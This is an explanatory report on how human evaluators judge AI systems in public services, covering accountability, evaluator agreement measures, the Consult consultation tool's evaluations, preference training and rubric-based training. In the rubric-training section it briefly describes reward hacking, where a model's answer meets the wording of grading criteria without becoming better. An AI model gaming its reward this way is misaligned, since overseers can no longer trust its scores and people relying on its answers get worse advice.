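# Human evaluation and feedback in building and running AI for public services

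## What human evaluation is and what accountability requires of a public service

Human evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) means people judging an AI system's outputs against stated criteria. In a public service, the output might be a chatbot's answer about maternity pay, a summary that a caseworker reads before an interview, or a calculation of how many hours of home care a disabled person will get. The evaluators might be specialists in benefits law, officials, paid raters or members of the public. Their judgments can take the form of scores, corrections, complaints or appeals, and they count as feedback only when they reach someone able to change the system.

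Governments rely heavily on human checking when they explain why the public should accept AI. Lucy Poole, a general manager at Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, said that its 2025 technical standard for government AI helps agencies "keep people at the forefront" at every stage of a system's life (IDM, *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*). The Scottish Government, in *Principles for using AI*, tells service teams that people, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions. Such statements promise both that people will check the AI and that the public body will answer for how it uses the AI, but a body can do the first without the second.

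### Models, systems and the stages of use

In government, "AI" covers very different systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort them into five types, ranging from hand-coded systems, whose rules programmers write out in full, to general-purpose models and agents. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, two American advocacy organisations, uses the term just as broadly, because a simple points calculator can deprive people of benefits as surely as a sophisticated model can. Even for a hand-coded system, evaluators have to check how the rules affect real applicants as well as read them. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which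 looks neutral but may shut out women on maternity leave.

A model is a trained AI, a mathematical function whose settings developers have adjusted using large amounts of data. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and writes answers to requests. It splits the request into fragments called tokens, converts them into lists of numbers that capture something of their meaning, and calculates which words are likely to follow. Likely words can be false, and the UK government warns in *AI Insights: Generative AI* (2025) that such models produce plausible responses and do make errors. These errors are hard for an evaluator to spot because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one.

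The system is what the public body gives people to use: the model together with its documents, instructions, filters and screens. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which combines a language model with a search step, according to *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* from Defra, the UK's environment department. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that GOV.UK Chat, the British government's experimental chatbot, works this way. The team cuts its documents into short passages and converts each one into numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the system converts it the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the request. The language model then writes its answer from that material. None of this alters the model, according to the companion guidance *AI Insights: RAG Systems*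 (2025), so a team can often correct an outdated answer by replacing a document.

Retrieval makes an LLM less likely to invent details, but it does not eliminate the problem. The search may fetch the wrong passage, and when passages are incomplete or contradict one another, the LLM may still make up details to produce a coherent reply. An evaluator therefore helps the team more by noting that the search missed the right page than by only marking the answer "wrong". The fix might be to rewrite a page, adjust the search, change the instructions or ask a vendor for a different model, and different people control each of these.

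Evaluators in research and industry often overlook the complete system. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research both observed that current evaluations concentrate on models instead. A model's high test score is weak evidence that a council chatbot using it will give correct answers, because the chatbot may be drawing on last year's housing pages.

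People can judge a system at six stages:

- **Deciding whether to build it.** Officials and those the system will affect ask whether the problem calls for AI at all.
- **Preparing data and criteria.** The team chooses the documents and data, and settles what will count as a good answer.
- **Development.** Evaluators score trial outputs and developers make changes. Preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the kinds of answer people chose in comparisons, belongs here.
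- **Pre-release testing.** Trial users and specialists try the assembled system, and some of them set out to make it fail.
- **Live use.** Officials review outputs, users complain, claimants appeal, and managers watch for signs that performance is slipping.
- **Withdrawal.** Someone decides that the system no longer justifies its harms or its cost, and staff take the work back or move it elsewhere.

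The sequence is less orderly in practice. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI system lifecycle* treats development as iterative, so a team that finds problems after release goes back to its requirements. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would start earlier than most agencies do, by asking how claimants want the existing benefits programme to work before anyone proposes a technology. They object that American agencies formally consult the public, if at all, only after finalising their plans. By then a critic might improve the wording of a notice, but has little chance of stopping the project.

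Buying a system narrows the choices further. Under the Australian standard, an agency that adapts a ready-made model and runs the system itself can do its own evaluation, much as if it had built everything. If a vendor builds and runs most of the system, the agency may need an agreement with that vendor to meet the standard's requirements on evaluation and deployment, but it must still monitor the results. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity workers about AI in British local government. One described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", sending in feedback with no guarantee of a timely change.

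### Accountability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, here a public body or one of its officials, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An observer can check whether this relationship exists. The everyday political meaning is broader, something close to good government, and almost any agency can claim it. Courts, parliaments, auditors, ombudsmen and professional tribunals can all serve as forums. It is more doubtful whether associations of service users can, because they often lack any power to judge or punish.

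The consequences can be a fine, but they can also be a minister's resignation or an official having to explain a failure on television. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still obtain redress, and audit offices usually rely on parliament to press their recommendations. Some scholars would drop consequences from the definition and keep only reporting and debate. Bovens keeps them because, without at least the possibility of a sanction, an actor is merely volunteering information. Keeping them seems right for AI, where public bodies volunteer a good deal of information.

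Transparency alone does not meet this test. A department can publish every score its chatbot has earned without any particular body having to read the scores, ask about the bad ones or act on the reply. Publication gives a forum the facts it needs, but a forum still has to exist. Bovens separates accountability from consultation on similar grounds. Inviting claimants to comment on a planned system may give them influence beforehand, but it does not oblige the department to justify afterwards what it did. Similarly, pressing the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer may improve the answer for the next person, but it does not give the person who pressed it a right to an explanation.

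A forum must also work out whom to question. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for it. AI adds more contributors, and Rystrøm and colleagues list the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it. One of Bovens's remedies, treating the organisation as the actor, suits this situation because the forum can demand an answer without first identifying the individual at fault. Otherwise the blame may fall on whoever last handled the case. In *Humans in the Loop* (2025), an article from LOTI, a London organisation that works with councils on technology, Sam Nutt suggests that it may be unfair to make frontline staff liable for checking AI.

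Public services need this kind of relationship more than most businesses do. A shop with a bad chatbot loses customers, and its owner can see the problem in falling sales. A benefits agency gets no such warning, because people who are refused unemployment benefit cannot take their claims to a competitor. Administrative law in most democracies, as Rystrøm and colleagues note, also requires public bodies to explain consequential decisions to those affected, so a correct output is not enough if no official can say why it is correct.

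People affected by an error often struggle to contest it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe American claimants who get notices too vague to show what they would have to prove, spend hours on the phone trying to find out, and often go to hearings without a lawyer. They add that hearing officers often defer to the system's result. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system works. A single fault also recurs in every case to which it applies. Michigan used a faulty system to detect unemployment insurance fraud, and the resulting litigation has left the state with $75 million of liability. The courts served as a forum for accountability in that case, but only after the harm had been done.

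### Single decisions and whole systems

Officials who promise "human oversight" may be using either of two definitions, which Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban call narrow and broad. The narrow definition concerns how far a person takes part in a given decision. The person may review a finished output and keep or change it, use the output as one aid to their own judgment, or feed information to the AI and let it make the final decision. The broad definition covers the involvement of everyone with a stake in the system, from choosing whether to use AI to monitoring it in live use, and includes outside consultation and audits. They think the broad definition fits public benefits better.

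To show why, they give the example of an AI system that regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could raise the hours in each case for as long as the system runs, but it would be better for someone senior to correct the fault at its source. No caseworker can do that from a single file, and one who sees few such claimants may not notice the pattern. Overrides, the decisions in which a reviewer rejects or changes the output, become informative when somebody counts them. If the override rate suddenly drops, the two authors want managers to find out why. The system may have improved, or the reviewers may have slipped into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it.

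However, evaluating the system cannot replace reviewing individual decisions. Knowing that a system handles 98 out of 100 test cases correctly helps a manager decide whether to release it, but the two people whose cases it gets wrong still need someone to review their files.

Many public bodies have so far relied on the narrow version. LOTI reports that councils increasingly name an officer as the "human in the loop", who checks an AI system's output and then corrects it, approves it or uses it to inform a decision. Nutt doubts that this is always an effective check, because the officer may lack the skills, the time or any information about how the system produced the output, and the council may never have defined the job. Nutt also shares researcher Ben Green's worry that the officer's presence creates a false sense of security.

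### Evaluators and what they can know

No evaluator sees everything, and the blind spots are fairly predictable.

| Evaluator | Well placed to judge | Often unable to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | Whether an answer is clear, polite and complete on its face | Whether it states the law or the policy correctly |
| Subject-matter expert (someone who could answer correctly without the AI) | Whether the answer is right, and how serious an error is | How a worried or hurried member of the public will read it |
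| Caseworker or other frontline official | Whether an output fits the file, and which errors keep coming back | How the system arrived at the output, and what is happening in other offices |
| Applicant or recipient | The facts of their own life, and the burden of the process | Which rule the system applied, or whether AI played any part |
| Advocate, such as a legal aid lawyer | Patterns across many clients | The cases of people who never sought help |
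| Developer | Which component failed and what a repair would involve | Benefits policy and its exceptions |

The best evaluators are not always those with formal expertise. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that when a system matches records across databases, recipients are better placed than staff to catch a mistake, because they know when a record is not theirs. Experts who join after the criteria are set can only score answers against someone else's definition of success. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that organisations often leave domain experts out when they define what to measure, which leads to misleading evaluations.

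The people who can spot problems also tend to lack the power to fix them. Caseworkers, for example, are likely to be the staff best placed to spot a bad benefits decision, but they have little say over how the agency runs its systems. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to have "appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence" to challenge decisions. One well-supported official might meet that standard for a single decision, but changing the system behind the decision usually takes several people, who have to pass the finding between them.

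### Four links between evaluation and accountability

The claim that repeated evaluation makes a public body accountable for its AI therefore depends on a chain with four links:

1. A competent person finds the error.
2. That person, or a colleague, records it.
3. Someone with authority corrects it.
4. An outsider can check that this happened.

The outsider has to be a forum in Bovens's sense, or at least be able to take the facts to one, because the public body can ignore the result of a check that has no possible consequences.

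In the home-care example, a caseworker who knows cerebral palsy well sees that the proposed hours are too few. If she only raises them, one claimant is better off, but the next caseworker meets the same fault. If she reports it to a vendor's help desk that has no duty to respond, the agency has a record of an error it has not fixed. If a manager gets the fault fixed but tells nobody outside the agency, people whom the system has already assessed too low will not learn that they have grounds to ask for a new assessment. But if the caseworker does not know enough to see that the hours are too few, nobody after her has an error to record or correct, and an auditor who relies on the agency's records will find nothing wrong.

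## Deciding what to measure and who should judge it

Before a team builds anything, it decides what the tool is for, which faults count, what a right answer looks like and who will do the scoring. These decisions determine much of what its evaluators will be able to find. If no criterion covers a fault, evaluators may see it every day and have nowhere to record it.

### Asking whether the tool should exist

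In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) offer American public agencies questions for deciding whether to build a proposed AI tool. They argue that many failures in public-sector AI begin with how an agency defines the problem, and that most existing toolkits come too late because they assume the agency has already decided to build. They cite Michigan's fraud-detection system, which wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. The agency discovered this only after more than two years of use.

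The researchers developed the guidebook between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Each participant first proposed questions an agency ought to discuss, without seeing anyone else's, so that earlier answers would not steer them. The researchers then showed them the growing list and invited objections. Of the 132 questions in the final version, 52 concern the tool's goals and intended use, 38 its social and legal effects, 18 its data and modelling, and 24 how the agency would run and govern it.

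Some of the questions require staff to say what evidence shows that the problem exists and that technology would help. Another has them assume the tool works perfectly and work out what new problems this would cause elsewhere. One developer described managers who wanted a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The developer realised that it would send investigators more referrals than they could handle. An accuracy test would not have revealed the shortage of investigators, even if it revealed the false alarms.

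Kawakami and colleagues propose a process in which a facilitator chooses the topics, invites people from across the agency and leads a discussion of a selection of the questions (19 of the 52 on goals, for example). The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks and the main counter-arguments. The agency publishes the report and invites comments. An early version of the process required everyone to agree before the project could go ahead, but participants thought this impractical.

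The guidebook's main weakness is that its workshops are for agency staff, so affected people mostly become involved at the publication stage. Frontline workers may also hesitate to criticise a project in front of their managers, and one suggested that they meet separately first and bring their concerns in writing. The agencies involved had not yet piloted the guidebook when it came out. There is good evidence that staff and advocates think these questions are worth asking, but there is no evidence yet that asking them stops bad projects.

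Two British tools for sorting written responses to government consultations show what difference the timing of public feedback can make. According to *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the Department for Transport researched public attitudes before it began developing its tool. People were generally comfortable with the idea, but some worried that AI would misread responses in poor English, and the department later checked whether accuracy varied with respondents' main language. The Incubator for AI, a British government team that builds AI tools for departments, asked the public about its tool, Consult, in sessions run with the innovation charity Nesta. The 144 participants strongly supported the tool, according to *Insights*, the Incubator's list of its publications. The report on those sessions appeared in July 2025, several months after Scottish officials had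 used Consult on a live consultation, so the decision to build it had been made long before.

### Criteria, rubrics and reference answers

*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) lists six things that the Incubator tracks for every tool: time saved, quality of output, user satisfaction, running costs, number of users and potential reach. Only quality concerns whether the output is right, so a tool can do well on the other five while giving wrong answers, particularly if its users are officials and its errors harm claimants.

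Evaluators need to break quality into separate criteria, as the GOV.UK Chat team does with its six. One of the guidebook's participants asked how to weigh different kinds of error by their effect on people. A plain accuracy score gives all errors equal weight. But if a benefits chatbot wrongly tells one person that she qualifies and another that she does not, the first wastes an afternoon on an application, while the second may lose months of income.

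A rubric, the written criteria evaluators use to score an answer, has to be much more specific than "accurate". For a question about maternity pay from a self-employed woman, a specialist first writes a reference answer, which the team agrees in advance is correct. It might explain that statutory maternity pay comes through an employer, that she may be able to claim Maternity Allowance instead, and how to apply. The rubric then lists the facts an answer must contain and the errors that fail it outright. It also needs a rule for answers that are correct but incomplete. Without one, evaluators who all believe they are scoring accuracy may disagree on whether to pass an answer that omits how to apply.

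Small choices in the rubric can change the results. When officials edited themes proposed by the Department for Transport's tool, the department had to decide which edits counted as errors. It counted a changed title as an error even if the description stayed the same, a rule it called "arguably overly cautious". A looser rule would have given the tool a higher score.

Reference answers take specialists time to write, and they go out of date when the law changes, so each one needs a date and someone responsible for revising it. Writing and maintaining them is a burden for a large collection, such as the 770-question test set on American food assistance discussed later.

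### Comparing a tool with people

Many tasks have no single right answer, so teams compare the tool's work with human work. The Incubator points out that if existing human work counts as 100% correct, no tool can beat it, because every difference counts against the tool, even when the tool was right and the person was tired. The Department for Transport had this problem when it compared the themes its tool found in consultation responses with lists that people had drawn up. Only half of the tool's themes matched one on the human lists. The rest could have been themes that people had missed or thought too minor to list, or themes the LLM had invented, and the scoring could not show which.

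The Incubator suggests two ways around the problem. In one, a person uses the tool and a supervisor checks the result, much as a senior official checks a junior's work. The other is non-inferiority testing, a method from medicine in which researchers test whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a margin they set in advance. To apply this to an AI tool, a team needs to know how well people do the job, so it has at least two people do the same work and compares their results.

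Consult is a useful test of this approach because the Incubator has published several such comparisons. The Government Digital Service reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and plans to offer it to every central department from 2027. Consult proposes a list of themes for each consultation question. Officials edit the list, and an LLM then marks which themes appear in each response.

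The Incubator measures how closely two sets of themes match with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Consult marks themes A and B and the reviewer marks A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8.

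In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers divided the responses. Each saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed any they disagreed with. They made no changes to 60% of responses, and the average F1 was 0.76. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other.

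Whether Consult's score of 0.76 is good enough depends on the margin, meaning how far below the human score the team is willing to accept. The 95% confidence interval for Consult's score ran from 0.75 to 0.77. With a margin of 0.05, the whole interval would have needed to be above 0.76, so Consult would have narrowly failed. With a margin of 0.10, it would have passed easily. A team that chooses its margin after seeing the scores can therefore pass almost anything. The comparison is also rough because the human score came from a different consultation.

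Makinson and colleagues argue that officials care more about the order of the themes than the exact counts, and that the reviewers' changes hardly affected the order. This is mostly true, but the top two themes swapped places on the question they chose as an example. Consult counted 318 responses for theme A and 277 for theme B, but after review A had 250 and B had 329.

The largest comparison, in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions, used 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. Two reviewers checked each of 17,000 responses, and one reviewer checked each of the rest. Paired reviewers scored 0.71 against each other, while Consult scored 0.82 against a single reviewer. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

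I would not go that far on this design, a careful reader might object, because every reviewer started from Consult's ticks.

 

Because both reviewers start from Consult's themes, the comparison favours Consult even if those themes are mediocre. Suppose two reviewers each keep Consult's themes for 80 out of 100 responses and independently change the other 20. Consult matches each reviewer on 80 responses. The reviewers match each other on only about 64 (0.8 × 0.8), plus any where they happened to make the same change.

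The result is still some evidence that Consult did not make many obvious mistakes, because pairs of reviewers would have corrected those in the same way and agreed with each other more than with the tool. But it does not show which themes the reviewers would have chosen without seeing Consult's output first. Policy experts also gave further feedback on the themes between the two phases, so the two scores may be based on different lists of themes.

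The government made a bolder claim about Consult's work for the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales. Its press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The fairer figure is in *Insights*, where the Incubator reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses.

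In the Department for Transport's tests, its tool scored 0.75 when people had sorted the responses without seeing the tool's answers, and 0.93 when reviewers started from those answers. Some of this gap is probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever answer one sees first. But the two tests used different consultations, and paid crowd-workers did much of the human work in the blind test. On the three blind questions that the department's own researchers had sorted, the tool scored 0.71, 0.86 and 0.90.

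| Test | Did reviewers see the tool's answers first? | Tool against reviewer (F1) | Reviewer against reviewer (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish Government | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Consult, Independent Water Commission | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, Department for Work and Pensions | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Department for Transport, blind test | No | 0.75 | No F1 figure |
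| Department for Transport, live pilots | Yes | 0.93 | No F1 figure |

Blind scoring is slower, but a team can do it for a sample. Without a blind-scored sample, the team cannot know how much of the reviewers' agreement with the tool comes from the tool's quality and how much from their reluctance to change what is in front of them.

### Measuring whether evaluators agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which two evaluators give the same score. It can be very flattering. If nearly all the answers are good, two evaluators who tick "accurate" almost every time will agree almost every time, whether or not they have read anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

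kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two evaluators score the same 100 answers. Each marks 90 as accurate, and they agree on 88 of the 100. If they had assigned their marks at random, both would have marked an answer "accurate" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "inaccurate" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.33.

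The figure is so low because the evaluators rarely agreed on which answers were inaccurate. To agree on 88, they must both have marked 84 answers accurate and four inaccurate. Each also marked six answers inaccurate that the other passed, so they agreed on only four of the 16 answers that either of them flagged. Since the point of the exercise is to find bad answers, 88% agreement makes the evaluators seem much more consistent than they were at that task.

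This also happens with real data. On ten questions where the Department for Transport could compare human evaluators with each other, they agreed on 92% of their decisions, but kappa was 0.52. Most themes are absent from most responses, so the evaluators were largely agreeing that themes were absent. For most of these questions the department used Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two evaluators.

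Kappa has its own problems. It falls when one category is much more common than the other, even if the evaluators are careful. If our two evaluators had each marked 50 answers accurate and still agreed on 88, kappa would have been 0.76. Kappa also corrects for random guessing, which trained professionals seldom do. The verbal labels for kappa values are conventions, and a kappa of 0.7 is "substantial" on one scale that the department cites but only "moderate" on another. It is best to publish kappa with the raw percentage and the number of answers that each evaluator marked inaccurate.

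High agreement does not show that the evaluators are right. Two advisers who learned the same outdated rule will pass the same wrong answers, and their kappa can be a perfect 1. Consistency is especially easy for machines, but a model that repeats its answers will also repeat its mistakes. The Department for Transport cites a 2023 experiment by Gilardi and colleagues in which pairs of crowd-workers sorting texts agreed about 56% of the time, trained assistants 79%, and two runs of ChatGPT 97%.

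Disagreement is often more informative, if somebody goes back to the disputed answers. In the Scottish evaluation, reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. Some reviewers had spotted a theme missing from the list, some had overlooked a theme that was already there, and others wanted somewhere to put negative responses. A team can respond by improving the list, correcting the labels where a theme was overlooked, and clarifying how to handle negative responses. It also helps to see where disagreements cluster. On one question, a single theme accounted for 84 of the 148 themes reviewers removed, which suggests its definition was unclear. After rewriting an unclear rule, the team should try it on fresh answers, because the evaluators will remember what they decided about the old ones.

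Rewriting cannot settle every disagreement. Two benefits advisers might accept every fact in a chatbot's answer and still differ over whether it should warn that a new claim could prompt a review of the person's other payments. One fears the warning will deter people who are entitled to help, and the other thinks they have a right to know. This is a policy choice, and averaging the two scores or taking a majority vote would hide it. The team should report the split and have a named official make the choice and give reasons, preferably after hearing from claimants.

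### Choosing evaluators, scores and samples

Specialists cost more than general raters and are harder to find, but without a good reference answer general raters can only guess at correctness. The choice of rater also affects how good a tool looks. On all eight questions whose responses crowd-workers sorted for the Department for Transport, the tool agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another. On a question sorted by two of the department's researchers, the tool agreed with them less (kappa 0.60) than they agreed with each other (0.77). That comparison covers only 50 responses, but it is a reason to be wary of any claim that a tool is "as good as people", because those people may have been hurried crowd-workers.

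Having two people rate everything doubles the work, but having only one leaves no way to measure agreement. The department's researchers found a sensible compromise. They drew up a list of themes from 50 responses, sorted the next 50 separately and discussed any new themes. Once they agreed well on 50 responses, one of them did the rest alone. On two other questions, they saved more time by each checking a tenth of the other's finished work, and agreement was 0.99. The rise from 0.77 with the first method may reflect the different questions, but we would also expect higher agreement when the second person can see the first person's answer.

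Teams then have to decide how to combine the scores. An average is stable and easy to compare between versions, but many harmless answers can outweigh a few disastrous ones. If a chatbot answers 97 questions perfectly and wrongly tells three disabled people not to apply for support, its average will still look excellent. Teams can instead score by the worst cases, for instance by failing any version that makes a specified serious error, or by reporting the lowest-scoring topic beside the average. The Department for Transport's overall figure was 0.75, but results for individual questions ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. With worst-case scoring, however, one mistaken evaluator can block a release, and rare errors take many tests to find. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no serious error, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but with only 30 such answers, the same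 confidence applies only to a rate below about 10%.

For a public service, I think the serious errors deserve their own threshold, whatever the average.

 

Another weakness of random samples is that they mostly contain whatever is most common. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, all but 1,769 of them through four organised campaigns. A random sample of 100 would include about four responses from outside those campaigns. To find out how a tool handles submissions from water engineers or farmers, evaluators have to sample those groups separately. The Commission's policy experts read the long submissions from organisations individually.

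Tests also most often have too little data on small groups. The Department for Transport found no consistent difference in accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language. But only seven of its respondents had no formal qualifications and only 11 were aged 70 or over, too few to analyse separately. It had recruited all of them through an online research site, so they probably wrote better English and were more at ease with computers than many people who use public services. Recruiting more people from underrepresented groups takes money and time, and means going to places they already use, such as advice centres and libraries.

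Each additional language needs its own test. When officials used the department's tool on a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, it scored 0.94. But translators had first put the responses into English, so the score doesn't show how well the tool works on Ukrainian text. Translating English test questions is cheaper than collecting new ones, but it leaves out the spelling, slang and mixed languages found in real users' questions. Evaluators must also know both the language and the benefit rules, and in a small language community, few people may know both.

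## Turning human judgments into corrections during development

An LLM's developer uses evaluators' scores to train the model, usually long before a public body sees it. The public body can use scores to correct the parts it has put around the model, such as the documents and instructions, but it can rarely retrain the model. A misleading answer about housing benefit may come from a page the council forgot to update, or from a confident tone that the developer's raters liked. The council can replace the page, but it can only work around the tone.

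### How developers train on human judgments

After its initial training on large amounts of text, an LLM only continues the text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about governors, senators and a convention on plant varieties. Developers begin to correct this by collecting requests paired with good replies and adjusting the model to make each token of those replies more likely. After this and later stages of training, a model answers the same prompt in two sentences.

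The next stage uses comparisons, because people often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. The model produces two answers to the same request and a rater picks one. Even so, collecting many good comparisons is slow and expensive, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Developers cannot ask raters about every answer the LLM will ever write, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

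P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that half the raters will choose each answer. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the earlier example, a self-employed woman asks about maternity pay. Answer A is warm and confident but wrongly tells her that she will get statutory maternity pay. Answer B correctly points her to Maternity Allowance, but in stiff official prose. If 70 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is rA − rB = ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, whether or not A is correct.

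Training even penalises a reward model that ranks the correct answer higher. The usual penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. Averaged over these 100 choices, the penalty is 0.61 if A leads by 0.85, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 0.95 if B leads by 0.85. Some evidence discussed later suggests that raters do reward convincing errors.

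The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. If both answers are wrong, the rater still picks one, and the data do not show that both were wrong. Some projects let raters declare a tie, which *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, records as 0.5, but this does not show whether the tied answers were both right or both wrong.

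In preference training itself, the LLM writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the standard objective, which in simplified form is to maximise:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how far the LLM's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how heavily to penalize that movement. Developers include this term because the reward only approximates what they want. As Lambert explains, optimizing an LLM too hard for such an approximation can make the LLM worse, and one known side effect of preference training is a bias in the length of answers.

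β also determines how much influence a minority of raters keeps. If the LLM starts out equally likely to give answer A or B, and training finds the exact optimum, the odds of A over B become e^(0.85/β) to one. With β at 1, the LLM gives answer A 70% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to one, so almost nobody would see the correct answer, even though 30 of the 100 raters chose it. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, and a real reward model also has to fit many other comparisons, but a small β can still make the LLM give the answer preferred by a modest majority almost every time.

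Lambert describes preference training as mostly about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. It is now one of several training stages, and a newer stage rewards the model for answers that software can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Benefits advice seldom allows such a check, because no program can confirm that an explanation of an exception is complete and fair to the person asking. An agency should therefore not take a model's polished style as evidence that it has learned the agency's rules.

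### Training on experts' criteria

A rater who picks one answer over another does not say why, and a single score mixes accuracy with tone and length. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) presents rubrics as a remedy because rubrics give developers separate, readable criteria to train on. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes some rubrics that break a judgment into yes-or-no items and others that take their criteria from statutes or professional standards.

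The experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) shows how this changes the experts' job, since they curated the grading criteria but read almost none of the model's answers. It used 402 prompts that test whether a model can follow complicated instructions, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria per prompt, or about 3,000 in total. During training on 80% of the prompts, an AI judge (an LLM that scores answers in place of a person) checked the model's answers against the criteria, and the results became the reward. The judging cost about $12 for the whole run, far too little to pay experts to read that many answers.

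Developers can also automate the writing of the criteria. For *Rubricon* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 health questions using AI-generated rubrics, then tested it on 500 other questions using rubrics written by experts. It did better at every checkpoint than the same model trained on rubrics from a competing generator. Here the experts' judgment served mainly to test the result.

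A rubric makes the developer's aims easier to inspect, but it can still reward the wrong thing. If a criterion reads "mentions Maternity Allowance", an answer can earn the point by wrongly telling the woman that she cannot claim it. Shan and Shao list this sort of reward hacking, in which an answer's wording satisfies the criteria without making the answer better, among the field's open problems. Outsiders also can't tell how closely these experiments resemble the training of a particular commercial model. Lambert notes that much of the leading work stays inside large technology companies.

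### What a public body can correct

A public body that buys its model can usually still change the documents, the search, the instructions, the routing rules and the filters. Routing rules send some questions to the LLM and others to a fixed page or a member of staff, and filters block certain questions or answers. Before changing any of these, the team needs to know which one caused the failure, so it has to record the passages the search found as well as the final answer.

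| Cause of the failure | How an evaluator can tell | What to change | What the change may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source page is wrong or out of date | The answer matches the page, but the page does not match the rules | The document | Other answers that rely on the page |
| The search missed the right passage | The passage exists, but the LLM never received it | How the system splits or searches documents | Questions whose passages now rank lower |
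| The LLM misread the passage or added to it | The LLM received the right passage, but its answer departs from it | The instructions, or the choice of model | Length, tone and accuracy on other topics |
| No approved document covers the question | A specialist can find no source for the answer | Routing, or the collection of documents | Similar questions that the system used to answer well |
| A filter blocked a good answer or passed a bad one | The system's log shows what the filter did | The filter | Harmless questions that use similar words |
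| The reference answer is wrong | A second specialist disagrees with it | The test set | Comparisons with earlier scores |

The correction loop then has five steps:

1. **Read the failures.** A specialist reads each failed answer in full with its sources, because a low score alone does not show what to repair.
2. **Sort them by cause.** Ten failures that seem unrelated may all come from one badly organised page.
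3. **Change one thing.** If the team rewrites the instructions and replaces the search tool on the same day, it cannot tell which change helped.
4. **Rerun the whole test set.** Rerunning only the failed questions would show what the change repaired and hide what it damaged.
5. **Keep or drop the change.** The team records the decision and the reason, so that nobody repeats a failed experiment six months later.

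Suppose a benefits chatbot answers 160 of 200 test questions correctly, and the team adds an instruction to keep answers short. The new version gets 164 right. The change fixed 12 answers but broke eight, which all now leave out an exception for disabled claimants. A team that looked only at the total would miss these errors and keep the instruction.

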